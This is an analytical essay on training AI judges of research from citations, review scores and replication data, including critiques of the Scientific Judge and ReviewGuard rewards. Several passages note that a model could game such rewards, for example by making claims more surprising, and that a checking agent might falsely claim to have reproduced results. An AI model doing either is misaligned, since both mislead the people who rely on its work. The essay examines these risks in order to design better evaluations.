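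Some journals already separate the two judgements through *registered reports*, in which reviewers assess the design before anyone collects data, so an exciting result can't influence them.

### Citations of findings that failed

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations for 80 papers from the psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science* replication projects. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more per year. Only 12% of the later papers that cited a failed finding mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

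The press release misreported the difference as "153 times more" citations. In a blog post about the paper, Andrew Gelman and Carol Ting (2024) object to that error and to sorting papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether one new study crosses a p-value threshold. A reader of the post points out that the difference could arise even if reviewers didn't lower their standards, because startling results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention.

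The more serious problem is that the citation gap may not be general. It was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, where only eight papers had failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone. Arslan (2019), in *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?*, had also found no association there. Dougherty and Horne looked at 190 replication attempts and found strong evidence that citations did not predict, in either direction, whether a finding replicated.

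Researchers also disagree about whether a failed replication reduces a paper's citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap afterwards. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated an average decline of 14%. The two results may be compatible, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study was smaller and could easily have missed a modest decline. The gap in their study narrowed by 1.2 citations a year, with a standard error of 0.9. On either estimate, papers keep receiving most of their citations after they fail to replicate.

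### What a judge trained on citations would learn

A judge trained to predict citations may rate striking claims above sound ones, even if every study in its training data was done carefully. Suppose researchers test 1,000 unsurprising hypotheses, of which half are true, and 1,000 surprising ones, of which a tenth are true. Every study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. The unsurprising hypotheses produce 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so 94% of the positive findings are true. The surprising ones produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so only 64% are true. If surprising findings also get more citations, the judge will learn to rate them higher, even though a larger share of them is false.

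A preference for surprising findings can be reasonable for a journal, since one surprising truth may be as valuable as several unsurprising ones, provided that someone checks it before others build on it. Using the same preference as a training reward is riskier, because a model can make its claims more surprising with almost no effort.

There is only weak evidence that unsound work is cited more than sound work. But if citations are unrelated to replication, as the larger dataset suggests, training an AI judge on them would not teach it to mark down false claims. Its developer would need a separate measure of soundness.

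### Automated forecasts of replication

Automated forecasters could supply that measure, but so far they are less reliable than groups of experts. SCORE commissioned three systems. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they matched the spread of human judgements moderately well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

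A model that reads a paper's text can also learn from the paper's style. One earlier model, trained on 388 replicated studies, scored more than 14,000 psychology papers for replicability. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) found duplicate papers in that model's training data and a correlation between its scores and features such as language style. An author could improve such a score by rewriting the paper, without making the finding more likely to replicate.

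The best recent evidence comes from a public contest run by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE. Teams could use any automated method, so the contest didn't test only language models. Each team gave every claim a probability of replicating. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

None of the ten teams beat that score in the first round, in which they assessed 132 claims. The outcomes were still unpublished, so a model couldn't have remembered them from its training data. All 15 teams beat the score in the second round, after the organisers had released the first round's outcomes for training. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, median pairwise accuracy rose from 53% to 66%.

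Some of that progress disappeared in the third round, on findings about health behaviour. Andrew Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Round 3 Results* (2026) reports that only eight of 15 teams beat a Brier score of 0.25. The forecasts were still informative, since 61% of the claims in the top fifth by predicted probability replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But the models greatly overestimated the chance of replication for the claims they rated most likely to replicate. The round had only 41 usable claims, so chance could move a team's score by 0.02 or 0.03. The published comparison also uses each team's best model, so the results are better than a developer could expect from a model chosen in advance.

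The organisers want models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research, according to Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. That is a demanding standard, since the expert markets' score of 0.220 would also miss it, although that score comes from a different set of findings.

### Rerunning code and reanalysing data

Some checks take only hours or days, so a developer can use their results instead of a judge's predictions. *Reproduction* means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the published numbers. A *robustness* check applies other reasonable analyses to the same data.

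The main obstacle to reproduction is missing material. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in SCORE. Among the 143 papers that researchers could test, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. When the authors had shared both data and code, the figures were 77% and 91%.

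Even when data are available, results are harder to reproduce from the raw data than from the final dataset. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a check of 64 recent articles in the journal *Psychological Science*. Teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles from the final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, because they had to reconstruct how the data had been cleaned. An AI system that writes papers could avoid most of this problem by saving every step, and its developer can require that before giving any reward.

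Language models can already do part of the checking. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had models reanalyse the data from 180 studies and concluded that models can support systematic audits of published results but can't replace expert judgement. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, an experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), AI working alone reproduced 37% of results. Human teams with AI help did no better than teams without it and caught fewer major errors.

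A checking agent might also claim to have reproduced a result when it hasn't. The system in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) guards against this by making the agent list the results it must reproduce and save evidence for each one. The system counts a result as reproduced only if the evidence is complete and passes external checks.

Passing these tests doesn't mean a finding will replicate. A fluke in the original data will reappear every time someone runs the same code on those data. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports that correlations between replicability, reproducibility and robustness in SCORE ranged from −0.23 to 0.30. A reward for reproducible code would discourage invented numbers and coding errors, but the developer would still need another way to find out whether the claim is true.

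Replication can be quick when suitable new data already exist. Some SCORE teams tested claims on existing datasets that the original studies hadn't used, such as other surveys, and succeeded about as often as teams that collected new data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this kind of work, from finding the data to running the analysis. In machine learning, a developer can often generate new data by rerunning the experiment with different random starting points, which takes only as long as the computation.

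## Checking how reviewers treat novel and late-recognised work

With the usual spread of citations within a field, the top 1% of papers get about 12% of all citations and the top 10% get about 44%. A judge that ranks ordinary papers fairly well but misjudges the best ones could therefore do a lot of harm, and its average correlation with citations would barely show the problem.

Suppose a judge's scores correlate with the logarithm of citations at 0.30. If the judge instead scored each of the most-cited 1% of papers one standard deviation below average, behind 84% of all papers, the correlation would drop only to 0.25. But a funder that kept the top half by score would reject all of those highly cited papers.

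Reviewers seem most likely to make this mistake with work that is unlike anything they know, or that nobody needs yet.

### Novelty before and after the results

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers penalised novel proposals at a US medical school. They collected 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing the applicants' names.

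A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in any of the 21 million articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 6 of them are new, the share is 9%.

After adjustments for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, or roughly one standard deviation of the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the least novel proposals, those with a little more novelty tended to score higher.

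The study assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but it didn't randomise how novel the proposals were, so the novel ones may have scored lower simply because they were worse. Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The adjusted figure comes from 689 scores of roughly 50 proposals and adjusts separately for individual topic keywords, which leaves few comparable proposals. Boudreau and colleagues found that further adjustments hardly changed the estimate, but I would still treat its size as very uncertain.

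The random assignment does support another of their findings, that reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal's topic scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away. This may be because specialists notice more faults.

Reviewers of finished papers seem to be kinder to novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals: the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 in the physical sciences. They measured novelty from reference lists. For each pair of journals that a manuscript cites, they compared how often other papers cite both with how often random citing would produce that pair:

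*z* = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count.

If random citing would produce a pair 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pair occurs 20 times, its *z* is −3 and the pair is unusual. A manuscript's novelty depends on the 10th percentile of its pairs' *z* values.

Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%. Editors' decisions accounted for most of the difference. Reviewers' recommendations varied little with novelty overall, although reviewers at the physics journals slightly favoured it. Among manuscripts with equally positive reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often, and at *Cell* 18 points more often. Manuscripts did best if they combined a few unusual pairs with many common ones.

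Missing manuscripts may have exaggerated the preference for novelty. The study needed a published reference list, so it left out rejected manuscripts that nobody could trace to a later publication, including nearly half of those *Cell* rejected. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. If 40 of the rejected novel ones and 50 of the rejected ordinary ones later appear elsewhere, the acceptance rates in the data will be 20/60 and 20/70, a gap of nearly 5 points, even though the journal accepted both kinds at the same rate. The 18-point gap at *Cell* would be much harder to produce this way.

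Journals also take longer to process novel papers, according to evidence from about 700,000 publications described in Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022).

The two studies could both be right. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model in Gross and Bergstrom's *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021). An idea can only surprise reviewers if they doubted it beforehand. An applicant cannot overcome that doubt, whereas the author of a finished paper has results to show.

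In the earlier example, a fair reviewer would have thought the surprising hypotheses only a fifth as likely to be true as the unsurprising ones before any experiment. Once both kinds had a positive result, the surprising ones were about two-thirds as likely to be true, so most of their disadvantage had gone.

*Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) quotes Mario Capecchi, who shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in medicine, on how the NIH rejected his 1980 proposal to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because reviewers thought it had almost no chance of working. By 1984 he had good evidence that it could work, and when he applied to the same panel again, its critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

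A research judge that scores untested hypotheses is in the same position as the 1980 panel. If a small pilot experiment is affordable, running it before the judge scores the hypothesis would help novel ideas more than familiar ones.

### Citations that arrive late

Whether novel papers deserve better scores depends on how they turn out, and this takes years to see. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They looked for pairs of journals in a paper's references that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields:

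novelty = Σ(1 − similarity of the two journals), summed over the new pairs.

Two journals are similar if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. One paper in the study showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on a protein that controls genes. It cited 42 journals, which makes 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and the distances between the journals in each pair added up to 6.89, enough to put the paper in the most novel 1% of its field. The discovery led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

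About 89% of papers had no new pairs. Compared with these, the most novel 1% had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field, which means about 16 in 1,000 got there instead of 10. They also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth.

This spread creates a problem for a judge trained on the logarithm of citations. Suppose one project will certainly get 10 citations, while another has a 10% chance of 200 and a 90% chance of none. The second has the higher average, 20 against 10. But on the scale log₁₀(1 + citations), the first averages 1.04 and the second 0.23. A judge that predicted this average perfectly would choose the safe project.

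The length of the citation window matters even more. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely, and the gap kept growing. Moderately novel papers were less likely for the first few years and took at least nine years to become more likely.

Much of the delay arises because highly novel papers get their extra citations from other fields, where researchers take longer to find them. Even after 15 years, these papers were no more likely than others to be top cited within their own field, but their odds of being top cited by other fields were 95% higher. This is a reason to include people from several fields when judging novel work. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), a field experiment with 354 evaluators and 101 entries to a NASA robotics challenge,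 also argues that varied expertise helps evaluators recognise innovation.

These results depend on an imperfect measure. Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years, to exclude meaningless combinations. That condition also excludes some ideas that nobody took up, which probably makes novelty look more successful than it is. It also means nobody can calculate the score when a paper comes out. Wang and colleagues also mention a study by Azoulay and colleagues that measured novelty by unusual keyword pairs, much as Boudreau and colleagues did, and found that more novel papers received fewer citations. By that measure, a penalty on novel proposals might be partly deserved.

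All three measures detect unusual combinations of existing material, not new ideas as such. They can miss a new instrument or an unexpected observation in a familiar field, and may give a high score to a routine use of one field's statistics in another.

### Papers that waited decades

Some papers wait much longer than four years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition in 22 million papers. Their "beauty coefficient" compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak:

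*B* = Σ(*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*),

where *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓₜ* is the height of the line, and the sum runs up to the peak. Take a paper with no citations for four years and then 20 in the next. The line passes through 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, so *B* is 5 + 10 + 15 = 30. A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line has a *B* of 0.

A *B* of about 33 was enough to place a paper in the top 1% of the full dataset. The top 1% therefore includes papers recognised after only a few years, as well as extreme cases such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics, whose citations began to rise sharply around 1994. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

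The growth of the scientific literature alone could produce late citations, since later years have more papers that can cite earlier work. Ke and colleagues tested this by shuffling citations among physics papers while keeping their order in time. The highest *B* in the shuffled data was 30, whereas one real paper from 1951 had a *B* of 1,722.

Researchers disagree about whether delayed recognition is rare. Ke and colleagues say it is not exceptional, because *B* varies continuously and no natural cutoff separates delayed papers from ordinary ones. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it more or less rare. Both descriptions fit the data, since most papers have a low *B* and the number that count as delayed depends on the cutoff chosen. Very long delays are unusual. According to van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), a paper that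 has gone almost unnoticed becomes much less likely to be discovered as the years pass.

A late rise in citations doesn't prove that a paper's first readers misjudged it. Several of the extreme cases are methods, such as a 1927 formula for the margin of error of a proportion and a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide. Researchers in other fields found uses for them that the original readers could hardly have predicted.

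Scientists may also overlook a paper that inventors are already using. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delays in citations by papers and by patents separately, and the two delays had a correlation of only 0.09.

### Famous rejections

The best-known evidence against peer review is a list of prize-winning discoveries that journals turned down. Campanario found 24 Nobel laureates whose prize-winning work had met resistance from editors or referees. *Nature* and *Science* rejected an early report by Kary Mullis on the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way to copy DNA.

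Some of these rejections are weak evidence of how anyone judged the discovery. *Nature* told Hans Krebs in 1937 that it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and offered to keep his until there was room. Inquirer News' *Not so fast* reports that in 1992 the journal told Peter Ratcliffe, who won a Nobel Prize in 2019, that his paper would suit a specialist journal better. Other rejections were justified. A referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, and Frank Macfarlane Burnet collected more data after an editor said he had too little.

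The larger problem is that the list includes only important papers that were rejected. To judge reviewers, we also need to count the important papers they accepted and the unimportant papers they accepted and rejected. Suppose journals receive 10,000 papers, of which 20 will win prizes, and accept 2,000. Reviewers who chose at random would reject about 16 of the 20, while very good reviewers might reject only 5. Both groups would produce stories of rejected prizewinners, so we couldn't tell the two groups apart from a collection of such stories. The collection would also leave out the 7,995 rejections that the good reviewers got right.

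Campanario says that his sample is not systematic and the results don't apply to laureates in general. His list shows that reviewers can reject very important work, but not how often they do. When researchers had more complete counts, as with the three medical journals that rejected their 14 most cited manuscripts, chance could explain the result.

### Experts' choices in mathematics

Mathematics offers a fairer test because experts once picked out important papers from almost the entire field. Between 1995 and 2006, *Mathematical Reviews* gave "featured reviews" to papers that its editors and outside mathematicians considered especially important. They chose the papers around the time of publication, before citations could influence their choices.

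In *Citations versus expert opinions*, Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues (2020) compared 734 of these papers with the 1,559 most cited papers in mathematics, roughly the top 1%. The two lists shared 122 papers. The correlation between being on one list and being on the other was at most 0.11, and the researchers concluded that expert opinions and citations are largely independent.

That conclusion understates how well the experts did. If they had chosen at random, about 7 of their papers would have been highly cited, so they did 17 times better than chance. The correlation is low partly because both lists are tiny compared with the 163,648 papers in the field, and partly because they differ in length. Even if every featured paper had been highly cited, the correlation would have been only 0.68.

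But someone who relied on the experts alone would have missed 92% of the highly cited papers. The shorter list explains some of this, since even perfect choices would have missed 53%. Different tastes in subfields explain some of the rest. The number of featured papers in a subfield had a correlation of 0.91 with hiring at leading departments, compared with 0.80 for the number of highly cited papers. Featured reviews may also have brought their papers extra readers, so the experts' foresight was probably somewhat less than the factor of 17 suggests.

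Experts can evidently recognise some outstanding work early, even though the two NeurIPS committees hardly agreed on the best papers. These data don't show whether the 612 featured papers that were not highly cited were the experts' mistakes or important work that few people cite.

### Training and testing a judge on novel work

An AI judge trained on past verdicts learns the preferences of the people who gave them. A judge trained on grant scores may learn to mark down very novel ideas, while one trained on journal decisions may learn to favour them. Reviewers' scores from the same journals would leave out most of the editors' preference for novelty.

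An AI judge trained on two or three years of citations learns to recognise work that attracts citations quickly. Early citations are a convenient test for papers in general, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they underrate novel ones. Training on more papers won't correct this, because each has the same short citation window. A developer who can't wait longer could at least count citations from other fields separately, since novel papers begin to show an advantage there after about three years.

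The same mistake does more damage when a judge's scores are used to train a model than when a journal makes it. Krebs sent his paper to another journal, which published it within two months. A model in training usually has only one judge, and each low score makes the model less likely to propose anything similar again.

Model reviewers might also make the opposite mistake and reward the appearance of novelty, as the experts in Si and colleagues' experiment may have done with the AI system's untested ideas. A developer can check for this by deleting a plan's claims to be unprecedented and seeing whether its score drops.

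To test whether a model undervalues novel work, a developer needs old papers with known outcomes, and the model must not have learned those outcomes in training. The most useful measure is the share of the eventual top 1% of papers that the judge ranks in its top 10%. A judge with a correlation of 0.30 across the whole range would include about 31% of them, compared with 10% by chance. The judge in the example at the start of this section would include none, despite its correlation of 0.25. The test needs a lot of data because only 100 of every 10,000 papers are in the top 1%. Even with 10,000 papers, the estimate could easily be off by 9 percentage points.

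## Choosing what a model judge is trained to predict

A developer who trains a research judge has to decide what it should predict. The main candidates are reviewers' scores, citations and the results of completed experiments. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) found citations easier to predict than review scores.

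One study used papers from OpenReview, a website where conferences publish submissions and their reviews. An existing language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a small network learned from those numbers to predict which of two papers had the higher review score or more citations per month. For ICLR papers, the network picked the more cited paper in 64.8% of pairs and the higher-scoring one in 59.4%. For NeurIPS the gap was smaller, at 60.3% for citations and 58.4% for review scores. With all the conferences pooled, accuracy was 60.8% for citations and 50.6% for review scores, about the same as guessing. Conferences use different standards, so review scores pooled across them are a poor training target.

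Disagreement among reviewers also makes their scores harder to predict. In a sample from ICLR 2024, one reviewer's score correlated with the average of the others at only 0.41. The correlation was 0.33 for the network's predictions and 0.16 for the scores of a language model that wrote full reviews. A citation count depends less on any one person's opinion because it adds up the decisions of many authors.

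Citations also depend on the topic, which a title usually reveals. Given only research hypotheses, the network still picked the more cited ICLR paper 63.6% of the time, mostly by recognising methods and topics. Given the title and abstract, it also used phrases about results, such as claims to beat earlier systems, which an untested plan can't honestly contain. A target can therefore be easy to predict and still make a poor reward, as a paper's page count would.

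### What speaks for each target

Review scores are available within months, cover rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and partly reflect whether the work is sound. A model trained on them has no information about who will review a paper, so its best prediction is the average score reviewers would give, and it doesn't have to reproduce the noise in individual reviews. It may predict a panel's average better than a single reviewer does. But it will also learn any prejudice reviewers share.

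Citations exist for millions of papers in every field and cost almost nothing to collect. They reflect how researchers used a paper rather than what two or three reviewers thought of it on first reading. But they take years to accumulate, and a paper's citation count doesn't fall when its findings fail to replicate.

Experimental results are the most direct evidence that an idea works, and they don't depend on opinion or fashion. But they are plentiful only where many researchers test methods on the same benchmarks, as in machine learning. A benchmark result also can't show whether the problem was worth solving.

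Developers can also use other outcomes, such as citations in patents. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) compared models' scores for biotechnology papers with later patent citations. Two of its three scores picked out 89% and 72% of the papers with the most patent impact, but all three also gave fairly high scores to some papers with little patent impact. On its own, the 89% is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that rated every paper highly would pick out 100%.

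### How Scientific Judge learns from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built the largest judge of this kind, called Scientific Judge. They started with 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the gap in citations was at least 8 and at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 doesn't, because the gap is only 25%. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

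The model sees both titles, abstracts and publication dates. It writes out some reasoning and then picks the paper it expects to have more citations. It learns by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. For each pair, the model writes eight answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

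advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Suppose six of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

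Two limits keep the model from changing too fast during training. The procedure stops reinforcing an answer once it is 25% more probable than when the model wrote it, and stops discouraging an answer once it is 20% less probable. It also applies a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a model can get the full reward for a bad argument that happens to end in the right choice.

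The table gives the results for the main version, which has 30 billion parameters. Altmetric scores measure online attention, including news and social media.

| Test pairs | Number | Minimum difference between the two papers | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024, by citations | 1,000 | 32 citations, and twice as many | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, by citations | 904 | 12 or 32 citations depending on field, and twice as many | 71.7% | 83.1% |
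| ICLR papers, by review score | 611 | One from the top tenth by score, one from the bottom tenth | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Papers up to 2024, by Altmetric score | 599 | 96 points, and twice as high | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints, by citations | 160 | 24 citations, and four times as many | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4, a frontier model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained model got 11 more pairs right out of 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was better on computer science papers (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse on mathematics and physics. The training brought a fairly small open model to the level of a frontier model, but a developer with access to the frontier model might have done about as well by asking it.

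### The rule that both orderings must be right

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, counted a pair as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders. Random answers would score 25%, and a judge that always picked the first paper would score zero.

The smallest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. Its score before training was far enough below 25% to show that it was choosing mainly by position, so much of its improvement may have come from learning to ignore position.

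The rule also gives a judge that sometimes changes its answer when the order is reversed a lower score than an ordinary test would. Suppose a judge is right in both orders for 70 of 100 pairs, wrong in both for 10, and changes its answer for the other 20. It scores 70% under the strict rule, but would score about 80% on a test that asked about each pair once, in a random order. So the trained judge's 82.7% can't be compared directly with the 64.8% that Hoepner and colleagues reported for ICLR papers.

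### Why large gaps make the test easier

The choice of pairs probably matters more. In the main test, the more cited paper needs at least 32 more citations than the other, so a paper with 5 citations is compared only with papers that have at least 37. This excludes pairs with 5 and 15 citations, although many real choices are between papers like these.

The effect can be large. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with the logarithm of citations, and citations vary as much as they usually do within a field.

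| Pairs in the test | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 67% |
| One paper has at least 2 times as many citations | 73% |
| At least 4 times as many | 78% |
| At least 10 times as many | 85% |

The judge is the same in every row, so a judge that is right on 83% of widely separated pairs could be right on about two-thirds of random pairs.

Leaving close pairs out of the *training* data makes more sense, because which of two similar papers gets a few more citations is often a matter of luck. But a developer who wants to choose among ten plausible plans needs to know how accurate the judge is on close pairs, and should report accuracy separately for each size of citation gap.

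The pairs ranked by review score are easier still. Tong and colleagues first removed papers whose reviewers were unconfident or disagreed a lot. They then took the top and bottom tenths by average score, which gave a median gap of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. A typical pair might have averages of 8 and 2. The 88.5% shows that a judge trained on citations can distinguish papers that reviewers loved from papers they thought very poor, but not that it could help an area chair choose between papers averaging 5 and 6.

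Accuracy in biology was only 70.6%, even though the more cited paper in each pair had at least four times as many citations. With 160 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 77%, but even 77% is well below the results for the fields in the training data.

### Memory, fame and recent papers

A model might do well on old papers by recognising famous abstracts instead of predicting the papers' impact. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a link between a computer science paper's citation count and what a model has memorised about it.

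Tong and colleagues have good evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. The original 30-billion-parameter model came out in July 2025, so it can't have memorized papers from September to December of that year. Training raised accuracy on 194 pairs of those papers from 69.6% to 81.4%. Fame isn't the whole explanation either, because training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same computer science professor and on pairs with closely matched topics.

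These tests come close to a real forecast, but they have two weaknesses. The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, so the latest papers had only seven to ten months to collect citations. Counts over so short a period reveal little about highly novel work, which tends to be cited late. The training prompts are also dated 10 December 2025, which suggests that the training labels included citations made that autumn. If so, the judge had learned which subjects were attracting attention just as the test papers were coming out, information that would not have been available to someone using a judge in September 2025.

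### ReviewGuard's reward

*ReviewGuard* gives each paper a rating from 1 to 10, which is more like an ordinary review score than a choice between two papers. Its developers first trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the reviews of 16,861 machine learning papers. They then used GRPO to train it on the citations of 5,567 accepted papers, with four sampled reviews for each. The reward turns a citation count *c* into a target rating:

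target = min(10, *c*/5).

If the model gives the paper a rating *r*, it earns

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |*r* − target| + bonus,

where the bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it 7 or higher, and zero otherwise. The reward can't go below 1 or above 14.

A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 4 earns 10 and a rating of 6 earns 6.4. A paper with 200 citations has a target of 10, so a rating of 6 earns only 2.8, but a rating of 7 earns 8.6 because of the bonus.

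The target doesn't adjust for a paper's age or field. A 2018 paper and a 2024 paper with 20 citations each both have a target of 4, although the newer one is collecting citations much faster. The developers also tried a reward that compared each paper with others from the same field and year. On a similarly adjusted measure of citations, this reward raised the correlation slightly, from 0.623 to 0.641.

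Despite the bonus, this reward favours safe papers, as training a judge on the logarithm of citations does. For a paper with a 10% chance of 200 citations and a 90% chance of none, a rating of 1 would earn 7.5 on average and a rating of 10 only 2.3. A high rating would earn more than a low one only if the chance of 200 citations exceeded about 36%.

### Two headline correlations

The developers tested ReviewGuard on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. None of these papers was in the training data. Across all 2,365, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with citations. The more prominent figure, 0.776, is the correlation for only the 1,000 most-cited of these papers.

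Nobody could choose that subset in advance, because it depends on the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The rise in correlation is also odd, because keeping only the most cited papers narrows the range of outcomes, which should weaken the correlation. If the relationship were equally strong at every level of citations, the correlation would fall from 0.61 to about 0.4. The developers attribute the lower correlation in the full group to noise among papers with few citations, which could explain part of the difference.

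The model's correlation was roughly 0.61 on all 2,365 papers but 0.79 on a random fifth of them. Noise can't explain the difference, because a random fifth should give about the same result as the whole group, give or take 0.06. Either one of these figures is wrong or they describe different sets of papers.

The correlation for human reviewers has a similar problem. *ReviewGuard* reports a correlation of 0.492 on the 1,000 most cited papers, but the average human ratings it reports for each tenth of those papers are nearly flat. The most cited tenth averaged 5.32 and the least cited tenth 5.06, while the sixth tenth had the lowest average, 4.69.

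Reviewers gave only 1.4% of the highly cited papers a rating of 7 or more, which suggests that human ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8. With that spread, the averages imply a correlation of about 0.06. Even if the reviewers had ranked the papers perfectly within every tenth, the correlation would be only about 0.16. For it to reach 0.492, the gap between the top and bottom tenths would have to be more than one point, but it was 0.26.

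The model's averages fall steadily from 6.48 to 5.37, and the same calculation gives a correlation close to the reported 0.776. So the mistake is probably in the human figure, which overstates how well the reviewers did. Correcting it would widen the model's lead, but the inconsistency is a reason to trust all the results less until somebody repeats the analysis.

Other comparisons make the training look less important. On the same 1,000 papers, DeepSeek-R1, a general model without this training, reached 0.748 from titles and abstracts alone, though some of the papers may have been in its training data. A simple formula that combined the text with the topic, year, venue and authors' records reached 0.53.

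ReviewGuard ranked papers well, but it was not good at picking out the rejected papers that would become highly cited. Of the 211 rejected papers that later had at least 29 citations, it rated only 20 at 7 or higher, and human reviewers rated only 3 that high. In a separate group of 91 rejected papers, 20 became highly cited by the same standard. The nine papers that ReviewGuard rated highest in that group included three of the 20, while a random choice of nine would have included about two.

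### Searching for a rubric that predicts citations

A developer can also optimize the rubric a judge uses. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to propose a rubric and another to score papers on each item. A statistical model then used those scores to predict each paper's citations after 12 months. The first language model revised the best rubric so far, and the cycle repeated up to 200 times. A developer can read the finished rubric, which is an advantage over a judge whose criteria are stored only in its parameters.

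Zhao and colleagues used data from 26,707 conference papers and counted only "influential" citations, those that the research search engine Semantic Scholar classifies as making real use of the cited paper. The best rubrics predicted this count with an average error of about 2, compared with nearly 5 for predictions based on human review scores.

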